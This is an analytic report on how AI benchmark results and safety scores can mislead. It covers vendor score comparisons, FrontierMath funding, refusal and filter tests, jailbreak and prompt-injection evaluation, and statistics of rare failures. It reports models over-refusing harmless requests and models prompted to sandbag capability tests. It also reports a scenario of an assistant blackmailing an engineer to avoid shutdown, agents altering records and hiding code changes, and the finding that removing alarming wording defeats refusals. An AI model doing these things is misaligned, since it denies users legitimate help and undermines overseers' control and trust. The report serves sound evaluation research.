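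The AutomationBench gap is too large to reflect the models alone, and Marie suspects differences in the benchmark version, harness, computing budget or scoring. But Meta's higher numbers did not help Meta. Muse Spark's 49.6% is just behind Opus 5 in Meta's table, and would have been far ahead if Meta had used the 26.9% that the other two companies reported. In its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for the April version, Meta promised to use the better of each rival's self-reported score and Meta's own rerun.

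Developers also choose how much computing effort a model may spend on each question. OpenAI's scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any setting. Anthropic normally used the highest setting, but on a coding benchmark called FrontierCode it reported Fable 5.1's score at medium effort. At higher settings, the model made more changes nobody had asked for, and its score fell. Anthropic explained this, but a customer who uses the highest setting for everything will not get the published result.

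The number of attempts or steps a model is allowed also affects its score. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI put the lower figure in its main table. On a test of attacking recently discovered flaws in the Chrome browser, the scores in the table are 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, Sol had run into a limit on the number of steps, and scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about 7 times Sol's original score but 3.4 times the higher one.

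Finally, a developer chooses which rivals to include. Meta's table omits Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released the day before, and OpenAI's omits Muse Spark. Both omissions may be because several models came out that week, but that does not explain Meta's choice of comparisons in July. According to Fortune (2026), when Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 that month, it said the model beat older OpenAI and Anthropic models on some measures but did not say how it compared with their latest ones.

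Meta's best results in September, including the 75.4% on DeepSWE, came from a "max" setting that it was still holding back for safety testing. As with the Llama 4 leaderboard entry, customers could not use the version that earned the score. A later table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists cybersecurity scores for Anthropic and OpenAI models in the same row, with a footnote explaining that the two companies' scores come from different tasks.

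### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can also fund the test it is scored on. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored below 2%. The fact that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark became public at the same time. Fortune (2025) reports that a contractor for Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, then complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about the funding, and that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

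According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems, still unfinished at the time, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

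Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch conceded that it should have done this more systematically.

An OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, said the company had not used the problems to guide o3's development. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but wrote that "Epoch can't vouch for it" before testing o3 on the withheld problems. OpenAI's promise not to train on the material was only verbal. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* argued that breaking a written commitment would carry more legal risk.

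None of this shows that OpenAI inflated the score. But a company with access to the test problems can prepare for their topics and format, or use them to choose between versions of a model, without training on them. At the time, outsiders had little more than OpenAI's word that it had not done so. Access probably matters less now. In OpenAI's own table, Fable 5.1, from a rival with no known access, scores 87.8% on the hardest tier, compared with 97.6% for Astra.

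Test makers and developers have other ties. OpenAI's Astra announcement includes favourable quotations from staff at Epoch AI, the ARC Prize Foundation and Cognition, and reports scores on benchmarks from all three. Cognition, which makes FrontierCode, also sells a coding agent that can run on Astra. Cursor, which also sells coding tools, tests Anthropic's models on its own benchmark. Ganhotra notes that when Cursor launched its own model, it displayed scores on that benchmark most prominently. Leaderboard operators such as Arena may be reluctant to impose strict rules because they rely on developers to supply new models, but they also need the public to trust their rankings.

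### What the European review found

Eriksson and colleagues describe these pressures as a problem for the whole field. They quote an earlier study's phrase, "incentive mismatch", for the conflict between testing models thoroughly and publishing new ones. Careful testing takes time and tends to reveal weaknesses, while a new top score earns a publication or a sale. The many benchmarks created by industry tend to cover commercially valuable tasks rather than ethics or safety. Results are often hard to check. In one study the review cites, only 4 of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for reproducing the results.

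The review concludes that there is a strong "incentive gap" between academics, companies and regulators. Academics may care mainly about methods, while companies need to make money and regulators have to think about harm. The review also describes how a developer that wants to avoid regulation benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. In one experiment, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on such tests while still doing well on tests of harmless abilities.

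The review does not establish how often companies act on these incentives. Eriksson and colleagues looked for papers that criticise benchmarks and generally left out those that introduce or apply them.

### Pressures towards accuracy

Developers need accurate tests for their own use, because they can't improve a model without knowing where it fails. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new version from 20 recent ones, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit fully, so the drop does not measure memorisation. OpenAI published both figures, and had earlier publicly retired SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create.

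Some customers also run their own tests. OpenAI's announcement quotes the trading firm Jane Street on how Astra did on the firm's internal coding benchmarks. OpenAI picked a favourable quotation, but a customer with tests like these would notice if a model with record scores was no better at the customer's own work.

Outsiders can rerun public benchmarks, with mixed results:

- On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic's own tests gave Opus 5 52.3% and the older Fable 5 42.0%. The public leaderboard had them at 51.8% and 44.5%.
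- The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the version of Muse Spark 1.3 that customers could use 61 points on its overall index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Fable 5.1 at 66.
- The testing firm Vals AI measured Gemini 3.8 Flash at 81.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Google had reported at least 89.4%, according to IntuitionLabs, which took the Vals figure from a benchmark tracker.

### Why safety scores get less checking

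OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model", meaning the one that best does what people intend. OpenAI's table of alignment results has six rows, and only one includes other companies' models. In that row, Astra caused unwanted outcomes in 2.4% of computer tasks chosen to provoke them, against 9.5% for Fable 5.1. The benchmark is internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't rerun it as they can Terminal-Bench.

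Google's announcement, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, reports a "significant leap" in resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. It does not mention that the model did worse on safety in languages other than English. A separate document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), records a 5.4-percentage-point rise in the rate of policy violations across multiple languages. Google DeepMind says manual review found that the failures were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. But the document gives only the change from the previous model, so readers can't tell whether the rate rose from 1% to 6.4% or from 30% to 35.4%.

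Companies do publish unfavourable safety results. In the summary of Anthropic's document, the company describes its results on harmful requests as mixed and reports that the new model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. But Anthropic ran most of the tests in the document itself, so readers depend on the company to report the results candidly.

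Customers are unlikely to check a model's safety thoroughly themselves. A company that tries a model on a few hundred tasks will probably miss a rare dangerous reply, and it has little reason to look for harms that fall on other people, such as help with a scam or a weapon. Prompt injection is different because it can expose the customer's own data, and both Google and Anthropic cite outside tests of it. Checking for harms to third parties is left mainly to regulators and independent researchers. They can send their own harmful requests to a public model, but they can't check a developer's published figure without the questions and grading behind it.

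## Safety question sets that reward recognising alarming words

Outsiders often start testing a model's safety with public lists of harmful requests. The best known are AdvBench (2023) and HarmBench (2024). Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, counted more than 5,700 papers that cite these two or the main benchmarks derived from them.

### How a refusal benchmark works

AdvBench has 520 short requests for harmful help, on subjects such as hacking and identity theft. A judge, usually a program, decides which of the model's replies are refusals. Many researchers report the share of requests the model went along with instead of the refusal rate.

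The judge can be very simple. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", whatever else it said. HarmBench came with a language model trained to imitate human judgements. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), this model's judgements matched people's about as well as GPT-4's did.

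HarmBench has 400 text requests. Half are direct, a quarter are set within a longer scenario, and a quarter ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. *HarmBench* (2024) presented the set as a way to compare automated attacks with defences, and its first results covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. Sending a model the unaltered requests is an easier test than using those attacks.

Most models now pass the simpler refusal tests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. On three of its four sets of harmful requests, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, so those sets barely distinguish between models. On the fourth, HarmBench, it was 67%, where a reply passed only if both AI judges gave it full marks.

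Stewart and colleagues then asked whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse. If it does, one number per model and the difficulty of each request should be enough to predict which requests the model will pass. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The best method with one number per model gave the actual outcome a typical probability of about 72% (a log-loss of 0.322). A method with three numbers per model, one for each type of request, gave it about 77% (0.258).

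The copyright requests differed most clearly from the rest. Whether a model recites a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric, which has little to do with its willingness to decline a dangerous request. Suppose one model passes all 100 copyright requests and 200 of the other 300, while another fails every copyright request and passes the other 300. Both score 75%, but the first complies with a third of the other harmful requests and the second with none.

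### How refusal training attaches to wording

Developers teach models to refuse partly by fine-tuning them on harmful requests paired with refusals. This training associates refusal with the whole request, including its harmless parts. Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video, which contains the phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video". The model may learn to refuse in response to those phrases too.

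They tested this on a version of Llama 3 altered to refuse very little. GPT-4o rewrote each harmful training request as a harmless one, keeping as much of the wording as possible. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and fetching them legally. The model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions before refusal training and all of them afterwards.

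A model that had simply learned to refuse everything would produce the same result, so a milder version of the training is more informative. In general, the training minimises

L = α · (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless requests)

where α sets how much weight the harmful requests get. With α at 0.2, the model refused 71% of the harmless versions, but only 45% of looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details. The more closely a harmless request resembled a training prompt, the more often the model refused it.

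Training of this kind can produce a perfect safety score. In one run that included about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples, the model refused every request in two sets of harmful prompts, but it also refused 96% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. When the researchers instead used 248 harmless rewrites of the training prompts, refusals on GSM8K fell to 1%, but the model complied with 2% to 8% of the requests in three sets of harmful prompts.

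Commercial models commonly refuse some harmless requests. OR-Bench, a study of 32 models, found that those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones, according to *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a refusal test for biological risks. Some newer benchmarks therefore pair each harmful request with a harmless counterpart, to identify models that refuse the harmless one because of its wording.

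A model can learn to recognise alarming words without training on the test itself. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared one collection of safety-training data with several refusal tests and found only 2 of AdvBench's 520 prompts in it. A model trained on that data could still have learned what such prompts sound like. The same data contained 196 of 1,000 prompts from another test, BeaverTails, 185 of them word for word, so direct leaks also happen.

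### Alarming phrases and near-copies

Golchin and Wetter examined the wording of AdvBench and of HarmBench's direct requests, and found that phrases such as "steal confidential information", "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught" kept recurring. They argue that real attackers rarely state their intentions so openly. They don't support this with records of real attacks, and some people surely do ask bluntly. But a test made up mostly of blunt requests gives little information about how a model responds to less obvious ones.

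AdvBench's requests also repeat one another. Golchin and Wetter converted each request into an embedding and compared every pair on a scale where 1 means practically identical. More than 45% had a near-copy at a similarity of 0.95 or higher, and more than 11% had one at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a GSM8K sample of the same size. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% of its direct requests duplicated at 0.85.

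The comparison with GSM8K is a little unfair, because word problems are longer and use more varied names and objects. But the way AdvBench was made helps explain its repetition. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), AdvBench's creators wrote 50 harmful requests themselves, then repeatedly showed five of them to a language model without safety training and asked for ten more. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-copies, using a threshold of 0.9, only 207 of the 520 remained, so a score on the full set rests on less evidence than 520 requests would suggest.

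Across ten models, the average failure rate on AdvBench rose from 3.86% to 87.54% once Golchin and Wetter removed the alarming wording.

The 84-point gap is an imprecise measure of how much alarming words matter, because an AI model judged the replies and the revised requests differed from the originals in more than vocabulary. The models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o, are also no longer the newest. But even if the judge had been wrong about half of the failures on the revised requests, the failure rate would still have been 11 times the original one. A low failure rate on AdvBench was therefore poor evidence that these models would refuse the same kind of help when someone asked for it differently, though a high rate would still be informative because openly criminal requests are easy to recognise.

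### Safety filters on public and new prompts

Many companies also use a safety filter, a separate model that labels each request safe or unsafe before the main model answers it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, the best result of any filter, but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that contamination may be the cause but acknowledges that the study cannot prove it.

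The public and new prompts also differed in how many were harmless, with about 500 in the public set and only 10 in the new one. The right answer to a harmless prompt was to let it through, so a filter that let everything through would have scored 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones.

This difference explains the whole drop in accuracy, from 51.1% to 24.8%, for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B. Young's figures imply that it caught 21% or 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. Qwen3Guard did do worse on harmful prompts when they were new, catching only between 29% and 36% of them, compared with about 90% of the public ones.

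That still doesn't establish contamination, because the new prompts were also subtler. A typical request from JailbreakBench, one of the public collections, asks outright for a script that hijacks people's computers. In one new prompt, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into a company's vendor database. A filter could reasonably let that through, although the people who labelled the new prompts largely agreed with one another. The new prompts were also written for the study, and Young concedes that this may have favoured styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

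Some prompts were hard to catch even though they were public. On average, the filters missed about 45% of the prompts in two public collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One of those collections dates from 2022 and 2023, so developers had had plenty of time to train on it. The filters missed only 8% to 24% of JailbreakBench's blunt requests, depending on the category. The bluntness of those requests explains the difference at least as well as contamination does.

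Separating the two explanations would require new prompts as blunt as the old ones, much like the new problems GSM1k provides for arithmetic. If Qwen3Guard caught 90% of those too, contamination could not explain much of the drop. Either way, a company choosing a filter has reason to worry, because the 91% was a poor guide to how Qwen3Guard would handle a harmful request in business language.

A more dramatic drop is weaker evidence of memorisation. Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, tested a detector made by the company Protect AI. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks) and recall R (the share of attacks that the detector flags):

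F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The detector scored a perfect 1.0 on 50 prompts that overlapped with public data. On 200 JailbreakBench prompts that Neves and colleagues describe as unseen, it flagged none of the harmful ones and scored zero. They interpret this as evidence of memorisation.

But the detector is designed to find prompt injections. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* states that the model "does not detect jailbreak attacks". A plain request for malware contains no injected instructions, so the detector shouldn't be expected to flag it. The zero may therefore mean only that the researchers tested the detector on a task it wasn't designed for.

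Neves and colleagues also cite a study by Fomin that gives a smaller estimate of how much familiar data can inflate a detector's score. AUC, a measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless prompts, was up to 8.4 points higher on ordinary test splits than on whole datasets kept out of training.

### Answering TruthfulQA without the questions

Wording can also give away the answers to multiple-choice safety tests. *TruthfulQA* (2021) describes 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model at the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

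TruthfulQA's creators originally wanted models to answer in their own words, but many evaluators used a multiple-choice version with one right answer and four or five wrong ones. Many of the answers paraphrased one another, so a model could sometimes find the right one by picking the odd one out. The creators acknowledged this in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* and released a version with only two answers per question.

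That version has clues of its own. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of each answer:

- whether it opens with a negation;
- how many negations it contains;
- how much it hedges;
- how many words it has;
- how long the words are;
- how varied they are.

Without the questions or any knowledge of the subjects, the classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, where guessing would give 50%. Negation was the biggest clue. The project page for *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is natural in a test about misconceptions, because the correct answer is often "No".

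In an earlier study that Namjoo and colleagues cite, a small language model scored 83% after training on the answers alone. Some of that score may reflect knowledge, because a model can often recognise a false statement without seeing the question.

Models trained on TruthfulQA can learn the shortcut, though its existence doesn't show that a chatbot uses it when tested. The researchers trained several classifiers on the benchmark and tested them on 131 new questions in which the false answers had the features typical of true ones. A classifier built on a small Llama model got only 26.7% right, much worse than guessing. It got 45.0% when trained on a cleaned version of TruthfulQA.

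Namjoo and colleagues made the cleaned version by removing the question pairs that most helped the surface classifier, until it could do little better than guess. This left 476 of the 790 pairs. Fourteen open models ranked in nearly the same order on the cleaned set as on the full one (a rank correlation of 0.915), so the clues seem to have had little effect on comparisons between those models.

Other tests have bigger problems. HaluEval QA tests whether a model can spot made-up answers, but its made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3. The six features gave an AUC of 0.973, so a program could do very well with little more than a word count. A later benchmark, HaluBench, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA, and those examples have the same flaw.

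### Training on scenarios like the test

Developers may reasonably train a model on situations like those in a safety test, since they want it to behave well in them. Anthropic has published some of the most direct evidence on whether this training also improves the model's behaviour elsewhere.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional scenarios, such as one where a model working as an office assistant might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe the company's attempts to fix this. They generated many scenarios with a similar structure and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. The average rate of misbehaviour across three test scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%.

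The results were much better when the assistant in the training transcripts also explained its ethical reasons. The misbehaviour rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of such transcripts. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit that covered other situations, so the test result alone would have wrongly suggested that Anthropic had nearly solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

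Anthropic had already used such training in a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so the training data may not explain the whole gap.

A less obvious kind of training worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. This dataset was about one twenty-eighth the size of the larger set of test-like scenarios, but training on it reduced misbehaviour on the original test by as much, and the resulting model did better on the broader audit. The result resembles the difference between shallow generalisation and a real gain in ability, although the researchers measured conduct.

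Anthropic built the models, the training data and both tests, and the audit covers a limited range of situations. But the company had little to gain from reporting that one of its own products had a misleading near-zero blackmail rate, so that part of its account is more credible.

After Anthropic reported substantial progress on the blackmail test, researchers writing on its Alignment Science Blog looked for failures in other simulated workplaces. They found AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

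## What a good safety score leaves unmeasured

Suppose the model has never seen a safety test's prompts, the developer tested one version and published the result, and the judge classified every reply correctly. The conclusions a good score supports still depend on the number, variety and content of the prompts.

### No failures in 520 prompts

If a model fails on a share p of requests, the probability that it passes n independent ones is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians look for the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

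(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model fails on none of n independent prompts, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the bound is 0.58%, or up to about 5,800 failures in a million similar requests. A single failure would raise the bound only to about 0.9%.

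The bound falls slowly as tests grow. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million requests would take about three million prompts without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts, enough for a bound of about 1 in 700 if the model never fails. The table, based on Kaur's calculations, shows how often a model with a given failure rate would complete a test without failing.

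| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur doesn't conclude that safety benchmarks are worthless. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is strong evidence against common failures. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After a clean run, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it drops only to about 44%.

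Kaur's calculations also show that a bad result is not always more informative than a good one. One harmful reply refutes the claim that a model never does harm. But if the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, one failure in 520 prompts is evidence for 0.5%, because a 1% rate would typically produce about five.

The number of prompts needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and regards an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator should want evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. Meeting that standard takes 915 clean prompts when distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one, which is practical, but 92,097 when distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005%.

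### Prompts that resemble one another

The rule of three counts independent prompts. A model that refuses one request for a phishing email will probably refuse nine rewordings of it too, so those ten refusals are weaker evidence than ten refusals of unrelated requests. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective n = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0, similar prompts are as informative as unrelated ones. If ρ is 1, every prompt in a group gets the same result, so only the number of groups matters.

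If the prompts come in groups of 10, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts give only as much information as about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.58% to 1.1%. With groups of 25, they give as much as about 153, and the bound is 2.0%. AdvBench's near-copies fall into 207 groups, so in the worst case, where all the prompts in a group get the same result, its bound would be about 1.4%.

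Putting the effective sample size into the rule of three is only an approximation. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from group to group, but it also loosens the bound. With either method, if every result is a pass, the results contain no information about ρ, so the evaluator has to estimate it from other models or assume a value.

Developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to make the correction. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model that gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. That suggests a failure rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, but nobody can work out the failure rate per response from the published figures.

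### The same prompt asked again

A model that refuses a request once may comply the next time, because it usually picks its words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single runs of Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict from 20 runs of the same prompt. A single run matched that verdict 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three runs matched it 95% of the time. Turning off the randomness by setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee safety. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that a small Google model still failed in about 5.5% of runs at that setting.

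Small probabilities of harm matter because companies run their models so often. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts test sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models process every day. If each query has a probability p of producing a harmful reply, the probability of at least one in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 0.05% in a test of 520 prompts and 63% in a million queries.

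Jones and colleagues tried to forecast such failures from small tests. They estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful reply, even if the model normally refused it, and converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. They fitted that line to the ten riskiest prompts in a test and extended it to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be.

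In experiments with four Claude models, researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Such forecasts give far more information about rare failures than a pass-or-fail score does. But the method assumes that real requests come from the same source as the test prompts.

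### Prompts of other kinds

The rule of three also assumes that the test prompts are representative of real requests. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in English but complies with all of them in Welsh. It would get a perfect score on an English test of any length, and the bound would not apply to requests in Welsh. Extending the result to real use requires separate evidence that the test prompts are representative.

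Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a text similarity scale where 1 means identical wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A gap is expected because most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

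Attackers also choose their prompts instead of drawing them at random. If one phrasing in 100,000 gets past a model's training, ordinary users will rarely stumble on it, but an attacker can find it, use it every time and share it with others. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-max broke the rules in 0.33% of tests with plain prompts and 11.07% with jailbreaks. But Claude models had consistently low rates under attack, so a good score on plain prompts doesn't always hide a weakness.

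Testers can search for weaknesses in the same way. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a particular model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much, if it had to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Developers almost never report real success rates for their attack campaigns. A campaign that would have failed equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it involves hundreds of prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

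### Which dangers benchmarks look for

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for predefined, known risks, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 test for new forms of known risks. Five test for problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning, such as failures on unfamiliar kinds of data, and only two test for dangers nobody has foreseen. About two-thirds of the benchmarks use single exchanges, so they can't detect manipulation that builds up over a long conversation. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative.

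Most of the benchmarks also do not grade how serious a failure is. Of the 36 that do, only 14 include a principled reason for their grades.

### How often people ask

Yu and colleagues calculated their exposure estimates for Claude 3 Haiku, such as 1 query in 100,000 for self-harm, with a simple formula:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that belong to a category, which the researchers took from WildChat, a collection of conversations. Exposure is the expected share of all queries that produce a harmful reply in that category. Their summary table has errors in two other categories. The last column here shows the formula's results for the refusal rates and prevalences they list.

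| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Exposure as published | Exposure from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1.15% | 0.15% |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.12% | 0.90% |

An appendix to the same work lists the two refusal rates the other way round. With those rates, the formula gives 0.12% for violence and 1.15% for sexual content. The researchers therefore seem to have swapped the refusal rates and results between the two rows of the summary table, but not the prevalences. Whichever refusal rates are right, the model's exposure was six to ten times as high for sexual content as for violence, although the refusal rates differ by only about four percentage points.

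Two models with the same failure rate can also cause very different amounts of harm. Yu and colleagues tested how newer models respond to teenagers in mental-health crises. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The researchers estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate is rough because it depends on assumptions about how often teenagers seek such advice and on grades from an AI judge, which matched an expert's on 77% of 30 samples.

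Exposure still leaves out what each failure costs. To illustrate this, Yu and colleagues estimated the yearly copyright liability of a chatbot service with about 1,000 daily users. They multiplied five figures:

- a 0.6% failure rate for GPT-4 Turbo on copyright requests that use jailbreaks;
- a 1% share of queries that use jailbreaks;
- a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit;
- 3.65 million queries a year;
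- a typical award of $31,591.

The product is about $14,000 a year. The second figure covers all jailbreaks, because nobody knew how many concerned copyright. The awards varied enormously, and the researchers' low and high cases were $345 and $2.9 million. The same benchmark score could therefore correspond to a minor or a ruinous expense.

### Whether the test measures safety

A test can have plenty of varied, realistic prompts and still measure something other than what its users think. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, give the example of R-Judge, which asks models to label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, the combination of precision and recall. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labels every record unsafe has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, and therefore scores

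F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1)/(0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than that, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702 because it missed more of the unsafe ones.

Safety tests can also rank the same models differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared the rankings of 12 models on four benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings was no better than chance, at 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Grok 4.20 had the worst score on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but the best on AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. GPT-5.4 was among the best on AgentHarm and among the worst on AgentDojo.

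The 0.10 probably overstates the disagreement. Almost every model had a failure rate of zero on one of the four benchmarks, so that benchmark could hardly rank them. The benchmarks also test different behaviour, and a model that resists one danger well may resist another badly. Their disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid, but a buyer worried about hidden instructions should not rely on an AgentHarm score.

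Wang and colleagues point out that AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. An incompetent agent can therefore get a good score without refusing anything. Other safety benchmarks have the opposite problem and give more competent models better scores.

### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how far safety scores simply reflect general capability. They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Their method has three steps:

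1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate the others.
2. They calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. A model's capability score is its total on this combination. That one number captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks.
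3. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings.

If there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is

1 − 6Σd²/(N(N² − 1))

where N is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The researchers scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer.

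| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises common moral judgements | 0.82 |
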